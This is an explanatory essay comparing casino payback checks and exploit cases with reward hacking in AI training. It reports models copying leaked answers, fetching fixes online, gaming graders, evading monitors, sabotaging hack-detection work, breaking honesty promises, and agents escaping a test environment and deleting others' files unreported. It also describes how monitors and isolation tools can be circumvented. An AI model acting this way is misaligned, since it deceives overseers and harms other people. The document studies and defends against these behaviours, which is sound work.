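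The review missed many faulty tests. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. One set of tests, for instance, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not described in the issue. The 138 tasks were unusually hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 flawed tasks mean that at least 16% of the 500 have serious flaws.

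OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. The engineers were more than twice as likely as the agents and researcher to say that the main problem was tests that let incomplete work pass.

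*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) explains why overly strict tests are harder to prove than weak ones. One wrong patch that passes is enough to expose a weak test, but a patch that fails may simply be wrong, so someone has to judge it against an informal description of the task. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models compare each description with its tests, and both models flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro. When a model loosened the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified, 61% of 2,186 patches that had failed now passed. Some of these may still be wrong, because loosening the tests for tasks that neither model had flagged also let 29% of failed patches pass.

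Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of error in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. For each suspicious requirement, a model wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed on that detail, then ran the tests. In 55% of the 2,001 tasks, the tests rejected a fix that the auditing models considered reasonable. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 45 suspicious requirements without seeing the verdicts, and both agreed that the tasks did not specify 33 of them.

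A task that rejects every attempt does little harm in training, because each reward equals the group's average of zero and the model learns nothing. The damage comes from tasks that reject only some correct attempts. In one SWE-Gym task, the issue asked for a warning message without specifying the wording, but the tests required the exact sentence from the original fix. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two happened to reproduce the sentence and earned the reward, while four failed only because of their wording, so training favoured guessing the sentence over fixing the issue.

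Zhang and colleagues tested whether auditing helps by training a small model separately on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Averaged over three runs, scores on two other benchmarks were 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher after training on the audited tasks. Dropping the tasks that the model never solves, a common shortcut, brought no such gain. These results come from one small model and one collection of tasks, but they are rare direct evidence that an audit improves training.

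The evidence for closing exploits is weaker. On the audited tasks, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches and trained the model again, but its scores on the two benchmarks did not change detectably. The wrong patches may still have been harmful, because the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches and so could not show whether the model had learned to write fewer of them.

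## Monitoring machines in service and models in training

An audit ends before the public starts playing or the model starts training, and any flaw it missed stays in place. Nevada therefore requires some machines to check their own results while in use. In 2026, several AI developers published descriptions of similar checks they ran during training.

### Payback over 10,000 games

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's technical standards include a payback check for machines that incorporate skill. For each pay table in use, the machine must calculate its actual RTP every 10,000 games, compare it with the theoretical RTP, and keep the last 50 results. If three results in a row differ from the theoretical RTP by more than 4% (read here as four percentage points), the machine must tilt, which stops play.

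The direction of the gap doesn't matter. Unlike the 75% payout floor, this rule can therefore stop a machine that pays players too much.

The check works only if chance rarely produces a gap that large. Suppose, for illustration, the result of a single game has a standard deviation of two bets. Over 10,000 games, the standard error of the average is 2 / √10,000 = 0.02 bets, or two percentage points. A gap of four points is two standard errors, and a properly working machine will exceed it in about 4.6% of calculations. The chance that three particular calculations in a row exceed it is 0.046³, or about 1 in 10,000.

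The same assumptions show how quickly the check would catch a real fault:

| True gap from theory | Chance that one calculation exceeds 4 points | Chance that three in a row do | Average games before a tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 0.01% | 111 million |
| 2 points | 16% | 0.4% | 2.9 million |
| 4 points | 50% | 12.5% | 140,000 |
| 6 points | 84% | 60% | 43,000 |

(The table assumes that each calculation covers only the games since the last one, which the standard doesn't spell out.)

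If one large gap were enough for a tilt, a machine with no fault would stop about every 220,000 games. Waiting for three gaps nearly eliminates these false alarms, but it lets small faults run for a long time. A fault that raised a machine's return from 98% to 101% would give players an edge without reaching the four-point limit.

The limit is also the same for every game, although some games vary much more than others. In Jacks or Better, a single royal flush adds eight percentage points to the payback for 10,000 games, and about 22% of such batches contain at least one. By a rough calculation, three batches in ten would be more than four points from the theoretical payback, and a machine working correctly would tilt about once every half a million games. The standard doesn't name video poker, but Nevada's definition of a hybrid game, in which skill and chance both affect the outcome, seems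 to include it.

Players' mistakes can also create a gap between a machine's theoretical and actual payback. If the theoretical figure assumes perfect play and mistakes lower the actual payback by six percentage points, the machine will probably tilt within days or weeks of heavy use, even though its software is correct.

### What the totals leave out

Nevada's machines record money on meters. One meter totals all wagers and others total each kind of payment, so the payback calculation combines the results of everyone who played.

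Suppose customers bet $10,000 on a machine and get back $9,000. Everyone may have got back about 90%, or one customer may have bet $1,000 and collected $1,300 while the others bet $9,000 and collected $7,700, or 85.6%. The meters would show the same totals in both cases. If the theoretical RTP is 90%, the overall return matches it and the machine has no gap to detect, however much money has shifted from ordinary players to advantage players. The machine must also store the bets, outcomes and credits for at least the last ten games, but it doesn't have to record who was playing.

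Even an exploit that raises the total can escape notice if it is brief. Suppose players use a fault like the Game King's to take $8,000 from a machine that handles $50,000 in bets every 10,000 games. The payback for that batch will be 16 percentage points too high. If the players then leave, the next two batches will probably look normal and the machine will keep running. Someone would have to read the stored results to find the fault.

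Players can also create a false gap by changing how they bet. Suppose that a machine returns 88% on one-credit bets and 96% on three-credit bets. Its expected payback is 92% if players put equal money on each, but 96% if they make only the larger bet. Where such differences exceed 4%, Nevada requires separate wager totals for each category and a weighted average of the theoretical percentages. A developer who watches average reward during training has the same problem, because the average can rise when the mix of tasks gets easier, even if the model hasn't changed. (No gaming source draws this comparison. The other comparisons between casinos and training in this section are interpretations too.)

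### Generators, programs and reports

Hardware random number generators need continuing checks, presumably because a physical device can wear out or drift. Nevada requires the machine to run a chi-squared test on the latest 10,000 outcomes used in play. The machine must log the last ten test results, show a visible warning after a failure, and tilt after two failures in a row.

Since a properly working generator fails one test in 20, two tests on separate sets of outcomes would both fail about once in 400 pairs. But the standard doesn't specify how often to run the test. If a machine ran it after every game, two successive tests would share 9,999 outcomes. When the first failed, the second usually would too, so it would add almost no protection against false alarms. The test could also miss a predictable sequence, however often it runs.

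Games that run from a central server must also use digital fingerprints to compare their programs with the approved copies at least once every 24 hours. Administrator access to the server must require at least two people. Both rules would make it harder for an insider to swap a program after approval, as Eddie Tipton apparently did.

Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's Regulation 14, manufacturers and distributors must also notify the Board in writing within three business days of learning that an approved machine no longer meets the requirements. This duty depends on their knowing about the fault. It also covers only noncompliance, so a manufacturer that discovers advantage players profiting from a compliant jackpot appears to have nothing to report under this rule.

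### Measuring without adjusting

Regulation 14 bans machines that adjust themselves to their actual hold. Read literally, the ban conflicts with the payback check, because a tilt stops the machine in response to its actual results. The sensible reading is that a machine may stop but may not change its odds to get back on target.

Suppose a faulty machine with a theoretical RTP of 90% pays out 96% over 10,000 games. It could bring its average back to 90% by paying out only 84% over the next 10,000. But later customers would then have paid for the earlier ones' winnings, and the average would no longer show the fault.

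Training programs, by contrast, often adjust themselves to results. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, describe a language model trained in 147 environments. Their program chose an environment more often when its average reward was changing quickly, since fast change suggests that the model is learning. It gave each environment a weight of

exp(|g| / 0.1)

where g is a smoothed measure of the recent trend in reward. An environment whose |g| is higher by 0.1 is therefore chosen about 2.7 times as often.

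Reward also rises quickly when a model discovers an exploit, so this rule could send the model back to the exploitable environment more often while it is learning the exploit. A developer who adjusts training this way has more reason to find out why a reward is rising.

### 305 fixes during one training run

General Reasoning trained its model Avalon-M1 to work as an organisation, with a chief executive that can hire up to eight specialists. The developers had audited the environments before training, but many kinds of fault first appeared in the model's attempts. During the training run, the developers merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories.

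The developers audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. They looked for impossible records, such as a session with two final results, and counted sessions lost to technical failures. They also searched commands and outputs for signs of known exploits, such as an attempt to read the grader's files. They checked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, and reconstructed the work behind the three best sessions in each environment. They confirmed each finding in the original logs before acting on it.

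Their taxonomy has six kinds of reward hack. Each count is the number of environments with at least one fix, and an environment can appear in more than one row.

| Kind of hack | What went wrong | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Reference leakage | Feedback or error messages revealed answers or hidden tests | 60 |
| Constant answers | Giving the same answer every time earned much of the score | 16 |
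| Delegation | A program meant to be written from scratch called an existing tool | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | The model could find the solution in files, old versions or online | 14 |
| Reward design | The rule rewarded something other than success, such as making more tool calls | 11 |
| Lookup tables | The program stored answers to the public test cases | 2 |

Other fixes dealt with ordinary faults. Technical failures ended sessions early in 49 environments, and another 34 had incorrect grading or broken tasks. These faults matter because training treats a zero given in error as a real failure. For instance, if long solutions tend to crash the grader, the model learns to avoid writing them.

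The leaks were often simple. SWE-rebench V2, an open collection of coding tasks, listed every hidden test by name after a failed submission. SWE-Gym included each program's full history, including the later change that fixed the bug. SWE-smith introduced a bug as an unsaved change to a working program, so the version-control tool could display the bug and restore the original.

Closing one leak often led models to exploit another. After the developers removed the later history from a collection called OpenSWE, 24 of 66 sessions in one audit downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, while the rest averaged 0.05. The overall average of about 0.24 could pass for the result of a mediocre model that didn't cheat, but the GitHub sessions earned about 87% of the total score.

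The developers couldn't always turn off the network, because some tasks require installing software. Instead, they wrote rules for individual sites and paths and applied them before the model's first command. Even a legitimate software library could reveal an answer if it also offered a later version of the program the model was supposed to fix.

### Scores that expose a shortcut

Searching for identical scores revealed exploits that required no hidden answers. In one environment, the model had to build an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Printing "error" for every test earned 28.74 points, or 75% of the best honest score. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly that score, which would be unlikely if they were all honest attempts.

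Some scoring rules rewarded guessing. A cryptography environment asked the model to separate valid test cases from invalid ones, and multiplied the two success rates. The developers replaced rules like this with ones that correct for chance. One is Youden's J, which adds the two rates and subtracts one:

| Strategy | Valid cases correct | Invalid cases correct | Product | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
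| Accept everything | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Answer correctly | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Multiplication stops a model from gaining reward by accepting everything, but a model that flips a coin still gets a quarter of the maximum. In a simulation, a guesser would have scored about 12,200 points, eight times as many as a partial but genuine solution.

The developers also added tests to confirm that empty, constant and always-failing answers score close to zero. These tests are an easy way to limit the reward for bad work, but they cover only the bad strategies that someone has listed.

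In one environment, the model bet on cricket and won 61.8% of its bets, while well-calibrated market odds implied 57.5%. Like Nevada's payback check, this compares an actual result with a theoretical one. Zarov and colleagues consider the gap consistent with the model remembering match results from its earlier training. The gap could also be luck if the model placed few bets. With 500 bets, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, so a gap of at least 4.3 points in either direction would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

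### When the monitor itself fails

In another environment, the task was to write a database server from scratch in Rust. One submission was a short Rust program that started a server written in Python. An isolation tool should have prevented this, but it had never worked. Whenever it failed to start, the grader ran the submission without it and gave no warning.

A casino machine would tilt and stop play after a comparable fault. Zarov and colleagues rejected that solution because a model could deliberately disable the isolation tool, turning every grade into an error and ending the session without a score rather than with a zero. They had the grader record the failure instead, and checked how the program was built before running it.

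They also rejected using fingerprints inside the model's workspace to verify the checking tools, because the model can rewrite almost any file there, including the program that calculates the fingerprints. They therefore keep reference answers and activity logs outside the workspace, and the server compares a list of important files with one made at the start. A model that coordinated changes to several tools could still hide them from some checks. The developers have not seen this happen, and the outside logs should reveal it if someone looks at them.

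Searching for known signs can also miss an unfamiliar exploit, and reading only the best sessions can miss one that earns a moderate score. If that exploit's scores vary, they won't form a group. The 305 fixes show how much repair the environments needed after an initial audit, but they include fixes for technical faults and don't measure how much reward the model earned by cheating.

### Cancelling the reward for a confirmed hack

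Xiaomi's LLM-Core team went further by changing rewards during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two models trained mostly on coding tasks. Before training, an AI "hack agent" attacked the environments and developers repaired what it found. They repeated this until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

Despite that result, some of the environments Xiaomi later published contained leaks. When Zarov and colleagues used the published coding tasks, they found the finished solution still present in 519 of 2,698, or about a fifth. The published versions may have differed from those the hack agent attacked, so this doesn't prove that Xiaomi's own models trained with the leaks. It shows why developers should check environments again after packaging or moving them.

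During training, Xiaomi's developers regularly audited the models' attempts. For many coding tasks, an AI grader also compared a group of attempts at the same task. If the grader found evidence that an attempt depended on a leaked or outside answer, the training program reset that attempt's reward to zero and recalculated the group average.

Suppose that one of four attempts solves the task honestly, one copies a leaked answer, and two fail. The table shows how strongly training would encourage (+) or discourage (−) each attempt, before any further adjustments:

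| Attempt | Hack rewarded | Hack reset to zero | Hack left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | +0.50 | +0.75 | +0.67 |
| Copied answer | +0.50 | −0.25 | No effect |
| Each failure | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.33 |

Resetting the reward discourages copying and strengthens what the model learns from the honest solution. But if the grader wrongly flags the honest attempt, training will discourage real work.

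The logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both models. This is encouraging, but the figure includes only detected hacks. If the monitoring missed half of all hacks, a logged share of 2% would mean a true share of 4%. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so even 2% of all attempts would be 500 hacks per step.

The grader also didn't cover everything. It examined only groups that contained both successes and failures, so it would miss an exploit that worked on every attempt. The program dropped such groups from training, so the exploit would not be reinforced there. A separate set of coding tasks used scoring criteria written in advance. A patch that exploited weak tests without using a leaked answer might not count as a confirmed hack.

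*IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes three layers of protection for another model for coding and computer tasks. The developers first removed leaked solutions from the environments. While the model worked, they restricted its network access and blocked certain commands. Afterwards, they used fixed rules and a language model to check the recorded attempts for signs of cheating, such as reading hidden tests or changing the scoring program.

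They left confirmed hacks out of training, as in the last column of the table, and kept suspicious cases for review. Leaving out a hack prevents the model from learning it but doesn't by itself teach the model to avoid it. IQuest-Q1's reinforcement learning also included penalties for reward hacking, which could teach the model to avoid it.

The blocking rules came from hacks the developers had already seen, so a new kind of exploit would pass through this layer at least once. The later check might then catch it and lead to a new rule. The account of these layers gives no detection rates, so it's hard to tell how much each one contributed.

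### Auditing a learned reward

Many tasks have no tests to run, so developers may train a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new ones. The model can learn to favour traits that merely tend to accompany good answers, such as length or agreement with the user.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained two opponents against a fixed reward model. A "Hacker" looked for responses that scored highly and escaped detection. An "Auditor" learned to recognise them from the reward model's internal calculations. They then trained a new model with the reward

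R × A^γ

where R is the original reward, A is the Auditor's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the response is genuine, and γ controls how severe the reduction is.

The reward model gave similar average scores to 500 genuine responses (0.91) and 500 exploits (0.89), all with high rewards. The Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. With γ = 2, the reward is multiplied by the square of the Auditor's estimate, so a response with an estimate of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with an estimate of 0.21 keeps about 4%.

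The method worked well but did not eliminate hacking. The table gives results for one model, Llama-3.1-8B. "Sycophancy" is the rate at which the model gave in to a user who disagreed with a correct answer, and "code gaming" is the rate at which it exploited visible tests.

| Measure | Before reward training | Ordinary reward training | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
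| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |
| Held-out coding tests passed | 31.6% | 37.1% | 38.4% |

The Auditor prevented most of the increase in code gaming without reducing the coding score, but the final rate was still nearly five times the original.

The Auditor misclassified roughly 4% to 9% of responses, depending on the task and the kind of error. Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms when hacks are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 responses are exploits and the Auditor is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. It will flag 190 of the 200 exploits, but also 490 of the 9,800 genuine responses, so 72% of its flags will be wrong. A monitor that judges each response separately has to act on a single result, whereas a slot machine can wait for three bad results before it stops. Reducing a reward by degrees makes the monitor's borderline mistakes less harmful.

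An Auditor trained on one kind of hack may also be poor at detecting another. Beigi and colleagues measured this with a score equal to the probability that the Auditor rates a random genuine response above a random exploit, so guessing gives 0.5. Auditors trained on sycophancy or excessive length scored 0.75 to 0.77 on each other's task. Scores across tasks fell to between 0.55 and 0.62 when either the training or the test involved code gaming. The hacking itself spread more easily than the ability to detect it. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%.

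The Auditor stays fixed while the new model trains, so its protection depends on how thoroughly the Hacker searched beforehand. Wong and Engels (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors used in training. However, *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports that monitors still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of hacks after training.

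The method also requires access to the reward model's internal calculations, which an outside auditor may not have. It looks for responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes about people's preferences. If the people who compared the responses consistently preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the reward model could learn that preference accurately, and the Auditor might flag nothing.

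## What follows once an exploit is found

A casino that discovers an exploit has to deal with the flaw, the player and the money. It can fix the game without worrying about what the exploit has done to the player's character. An AI developer who repairs an environment still has a model that trained on the flaw, and that training may have changed how the model behaves elsewhere. (No gaming source draws this comparison, and the others in this section are interpretations too.)

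### Fixing the game or removing the player

The quickest fix is often to disable the exploited feature or withdraw the game. Turning off the Double Up feature ended the Game King fault at the Fremont, and Ontario's lottery withdrew its tic-tac-toe tickets. A regulator can also order the manufacturer to change a game, or revoke the game's approval, which removes it from every casino in the jurisdiction.

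A casino can also bar the player instead of changing the game. Nevada casinos may generally ask card counters to leave, but New Jersey casinos may not. Ken Uston, a professional card counter, challenged the ban an Atlantic City casino imposed on him in 1979. In 1982 the state's Supreme Court held that only the regulator could set the rules of blackjack, and the regulator had made no rule against counting. Casinos there had to rely on other measures, such as using more decks and shuffling more often.

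Barring a player leaves the flaw in place, so the next skilled player can exploit it too. The equivalent in training would be to discard one model and train its successor in the same environment.

Operators often do neither, because a countermeasure can cost more than the exploit. Suppose that ordinary customers bet $10,000 an hour at a blackjack table and the casino keeps 2%, or $200. Shuffling more often would cut the number of hands by a fifth and cost the casino $40 an hour. A card counter who bets $4,000 an hour with a 1% edge also costs it $40 an hour, but if one sits down only one hour in ten, the average loss is $4. (The figures are invented.)

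In 1964, Las Vegas casinos tightened their blackjack rules because Edward Thorp's book *Beat the Dealer* had popularised card counting two years earlier. Ordinary customers played less, and within weeks the casinos restored the old rules. The belief that a game can be beaten also attracts many people who can't beat it. Operators have even less reason to close an exploit when the winnings come from other customers, as in Cash WinFall.

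### Refused payments

A casino can also refuse to pay. In 2011 Pauline McKee was playing a penny slot machine in Iowa when the screen displayed a bonus of about $41.8 million. The casino said this was an error and offered her the $1.85 she had won under the normal rules. Iowa's Supreme Court sided with the casino in 2015, because the game's rules formed the contract between McKee and the casino and included no such bonus.

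McKee's case shows an advantage that casinos have over developers, although she hadn't exploited anything. When a machine displays the wrong prize, a court can check that prize against the written rules. In training, the model learns from whatever reward the program computes, unless someone catches the error first and sets the reward to zero.

The written rules helped less in two cases about the poker player Phil Ivey, because the cards and the payouts were both correct. In 2012 Ivey and Cheung Yin Sun played punto banco, a form of baccarat, at Crockfords, a London casino. The pattern on the backs of the cards was slightly asymmetrical, so one long edge looked different from the other. Sun asked the dealer to turn certain cards around, as if out of superstition. The dealer didn't know that this distinguished the valuable sevens, eights and nines from the rest. A machine then shuffled the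 cards without rotating them, so when they were dealt again, Ivey could tell before betting whether the first card was one of those three.

This technique, called edge sorting, turned a house edge of a little over 1% into a player's edge of about 6.5%. Ivey won about £7.7 million. Crockfords returned his stake but refused to pay the winnings, and he sued.

In *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Ivey had cheated, although the trial judge had accepted that he sincerely believed he was not cheating. The court reasoned that rearranging the cards by hand would plainly have been cheating, and that Ivey had achieved the same result by tricking the dealer. It left open whether a player who merely noticed a difference between the cards and bet accordingly would be cheating.

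Ivey and Sun had used the same method that year at the Borgata in Atlantic City, where they won about $9.6 million at baccarat over four visits. The casino had agreed to Ivey's requests, which included a particular kind of card and an automatic shuffler. It paid him, learned about the London dispute, and sued to get the money back.

In 2016 a federal judge in New Jersey found that Ivey and Sun had not committed fraud but had broken their contract with the casino. State law bans marked cards, and the judge counted cards turned to reveal their value as marked. He ordered them to return about $10.1 million, including money Ivey later won at craps. They appealed, and the parties settled in 2020.

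The casinos won both cases, although only the London court called the play cheating. Both courts cared more about what Ivey caused to happen to the cards than whether he touched them. By that standard, adding the configuration file that changed SWE-bench's reported results is tampering even if the model was allowed to write files there.

Ivey lost his winnings even though he sincerely believed his play was legitimate. A developer can likewise cancel a reward without establishing what the model intended. But what a model learns from an exploit seems to depend heavily on whether it treats the exploit as permitted.

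### What else a model learns from cheating

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model several ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through specially written documents or in its instructions. One method was to end the test program early with the code that normally signals success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning in real Anthropic coding environments, chosen because these methods worked there.

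The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its scores also worsened on tests of other misbehaviour that it had not been trained to do. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about concealing harmful aims in roughly half of its answers. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

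MacDiarmid and colleagues tested three kinds of remedy:

- Preventing the model from cheating during training also prevented the wider misbehaviour.
- Safety training based on human preferences worked partly. With ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training was more effective.
- Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts.

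The third remedy, inoculation prompting, is to permit the cheating in the training instructions. The researchers argue that a model learns from its original training text to associate cheating with other bad conduct. Rewarding cheating that the instructions forbid therefore strengthens the model's tendency towards conduct it associates with wrongdoing, whereas cheating that they permit counts as following instructions. The permission only limits what else the model learns. A developer who permits hacking still gets a model that hacks, just as a casino that permitted edge sorting would still lose money.

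The experiment shows that cheating can spread into worse behaviour, but not how often it does in ordinary training, because the researchers chose environments they knew were vulnerable and told the model how to exploit them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes the remedy, inoculation, as a partial mitigation and cites later work in which it still led to undesirable generalisation.

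### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a different outcome, which they call reward-seeking, where a model bases its actions on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking needn't involve cheating. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows the developer's intentions.

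To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader preferred one way of writing a list in Python and users preferred another. The second set reversed both preferences. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

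If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The two preferences have to conflict because, in earlier trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties shared it.

The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

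They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on, though more strongly in some tests than in others. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

A more serious test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. The documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

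| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it had seen any of the documents. Most of the gap therefore came from the other condition, in which the model became much more honest once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This suggests that its honesty depended on the reward. Safety training could have the same weakness if it mainly teaches a model what graders reward in the situations the training covers.

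Learning to cheat appears to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the original version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in versions trained to cheat on tests.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same increase in reward-seeking in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. This was a course project on one model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

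### Why varied training might encourage reward-seeking

One possible explanation for the difference between models is how varied their training was. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a deliberately simple mathematical model of training, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

For example, suppose a training run consists of 10,000 attempts. With ten environments, the model makes 1,000 attempts in each, which is plenty of practice at whatever works there. With 1,000 environments, it makes only ten attempts in each, so it has little chance to learn a trick that works in just one. But the habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 10,000 attempts, however many environments there are.

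In the mathematical model, reward-seeking reasoning that is rarer at the start needs more varied training to dominate by the end. The required variety grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity, because the plot of one against the other is close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. If that power were one, reasoning that was ten times rarer would need ten times as much variety. A toy model can show that this mechanism is possible, but real training might not follow the same relationship.

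Such arguments have so far been mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to test them, using a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked the framework on different models and training set-ups.

If more varied training does encourage reward-seeking, adding environments makes any single exploit less important but strengthens the model's general tendency to seek reward. Repairing those environments might not remove that tendency, because a reward-seeking model also scores well when every verifier is correct. MacDiarmid and colleagues' success with varied safety training doesn't contradict this, because they rewarded good behaviour in a range of situations and measured whether misbehaviour declined, not whether the model was following the grader.

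### Cheats that spread between agents

Exploits can also spread without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

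Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A casino that refuses to pay for an exploit removes most of the reason to copy it. But for these agents, a rejected cheat in the shared record still served as an example, so a developer would also have to delete it from the record.

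The damage can also reach outsiders. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

### How often finished models cheat

Some models cheat far more often than others. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often 20 models cheated while working as agents on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Other Google models cheated much less, including Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how often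 it cheats.

The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. It counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. These behaviors are broader than reward hacking as defined earlier, since nobody was training the agent at the time.

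Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, which helps keep them out of training data but makes it harder for outsiders to check what counted as cheating.

Rankings can also change with the test and the model version. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. OpenAI may have reduced cheating since then, but the two tests are too different to establish that. The tracker also doesn't show why one model cheats more than another, which could be because of flawed training environments, weaker safety training or something else.

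### An experiment in which leaky tests did little harm

The clearest counter-evidence comes from an experiment that Rajan's audit of coding environments proposed as the next step. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) trained the same small language model on the same 250 programming tasks under two reward rules. One rule used the original tests, about three per task, which accept some wrong programs, and the other used about 100 different tests per task. Zhang repeated each version five times, for 400 training steps per run, and preregistered the main comparison.

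The model trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on tasks held back from training. At 95% confidence, the true difference was below 0.75 points, within the maximum acceptable loss of 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance. Two other small models also stayed within that margin.

The original tests rewarded some incorrect programs. They raised the average training reward by 8.37 points compared with the stricter tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the stricter tests and found that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as faulty tests or time limits.

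These rewards did little damage because the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and such programs did not become more common among the rewarded ones during training. When a correct program and a wrong one both passed in the same group of attempts, they earned the same reward, so training did not favor the wrong one. However, in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program had failed the stricter tests, and those groups did push the model toward wrong programs.

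The 0.20-point result is less reassuring than it looks. Both versions improved by only about two points on the held-back tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the improvement. An average can also hide losses on a few tasks. On 47 held-back tasks whose original tests were leaky, the model trained with the stricter tests did 1.6 points better. But Zhang made that comparison after seeing the data, five tasks accounted for 60% of the gap, and the gap didn't clearly appear in the other models.

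Zhang limits the conclusion to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained for 400 steps. Larger models might find exploits that these models never tried, and longer training could give an exploit more time to spread.

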